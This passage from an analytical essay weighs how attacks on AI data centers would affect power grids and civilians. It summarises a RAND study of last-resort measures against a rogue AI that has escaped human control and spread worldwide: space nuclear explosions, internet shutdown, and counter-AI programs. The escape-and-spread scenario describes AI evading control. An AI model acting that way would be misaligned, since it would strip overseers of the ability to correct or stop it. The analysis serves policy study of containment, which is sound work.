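These estimates assume that the government keeps building at the planned pace while under attack, although investors might refuse to pay for buildings that could be bombed. They also assume that AI will speed up its own development, which makes any fixed loss of computing easier to overcome. If either assumption is wrong, the delay could be longer.

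Separate supplies would matter more to the grid in such a campaign than in a single strike. If 40 campuses of 500 MW each, all on the eastern US grid, stopped at the same moment, the grid would lose 20,000 MW of demand. The frequency response in Virginia's two July events implies a rise of 0.5 to 0.6 Hz, which is five to seven times the rise in July 2026 and probably too large for the formula to be reliable. If each campus were a hybrid drawing only 100 MW from the grid, the loss would be 4,000 MW, close to what the grid survived that month. If all 40 were islanded, the grid would lose no demand. The grid could also absorb strikes spread over hours much more easily, because power plants could adjust after each one.

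But remote campuses would keep civilians out of only the first part of a long campaign, because later attacks would reach sites that are harder to separate from homes. More than half of the world's AI computing is outside the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and some of it is probably in ordinary cloud buildings near cities. An attacker trying to destroy 90 percent of a country's AI computing would probably have to hit many buildings that also run services for banks and hospitals and share substations with their neighbors.

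A country that had just suffered dozens of strikes on its territory would very likely strike back. In the earlier formula, e would then be far larger than d, and the wiring of individual campuses would have little effect on total civilian deaths. The wiring could still determine whether particular cities had power for their hospitals and water pumps during the war.

### Measures that disable power and computing together

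Site-level separation matters least when an attack affects whole regions. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI system escaped human control, spread around the world and threatened humanity. It examines three last-resort measures: setting off nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics and power grids over huge areas, shutting down the global internet, and building other AI programs to compete with the rogue system or remove it.

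In theory, the first measure would disable both power and computing, but Vermeer thinks it might damage the grid more reliably than the computers, because ordinary building materials provide some shielding and large data centers may be especially well protected. If so, homes across a continent could lose power while data centers with their own generation kept running, at least for a while. Separate supplies would then make the measure less effective against the AI without sparing any civilians.

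Summarizing the study in *Import AI 436*, Clark expects that such a measure would cause mass death as health care and food supplies broke down. Vermeer also warns that other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war, and that people would lose equipment they needed to fight the AI. The study concludes that the measure may not be viable.

An internet shutdown would leave the electricity on but cut off services people depend on, as the Amazon fault in Virginia did on a much smaller scale. The shutdown might contain a rogue AI but would not remove it. Separate power supplies would not change these effects, since the data centers would keep running either way.

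Vermeer excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centers, because the study covers only options that could work worldwide. If an AI had spread to computers in millions of homes and offices, disabling a few data centers would not stop it, even if they were completely separate from the grid.

Vermeer says that officials who know which sites to stop would probably do better to cut power to a data center cluster or a region than to attack whole continents. If a cluster had its own substations and lines, cutting it off could leave nearby homes with electricity. Cutting off a region would black out everyone in it, while any data center with fuel on site would keep computing.
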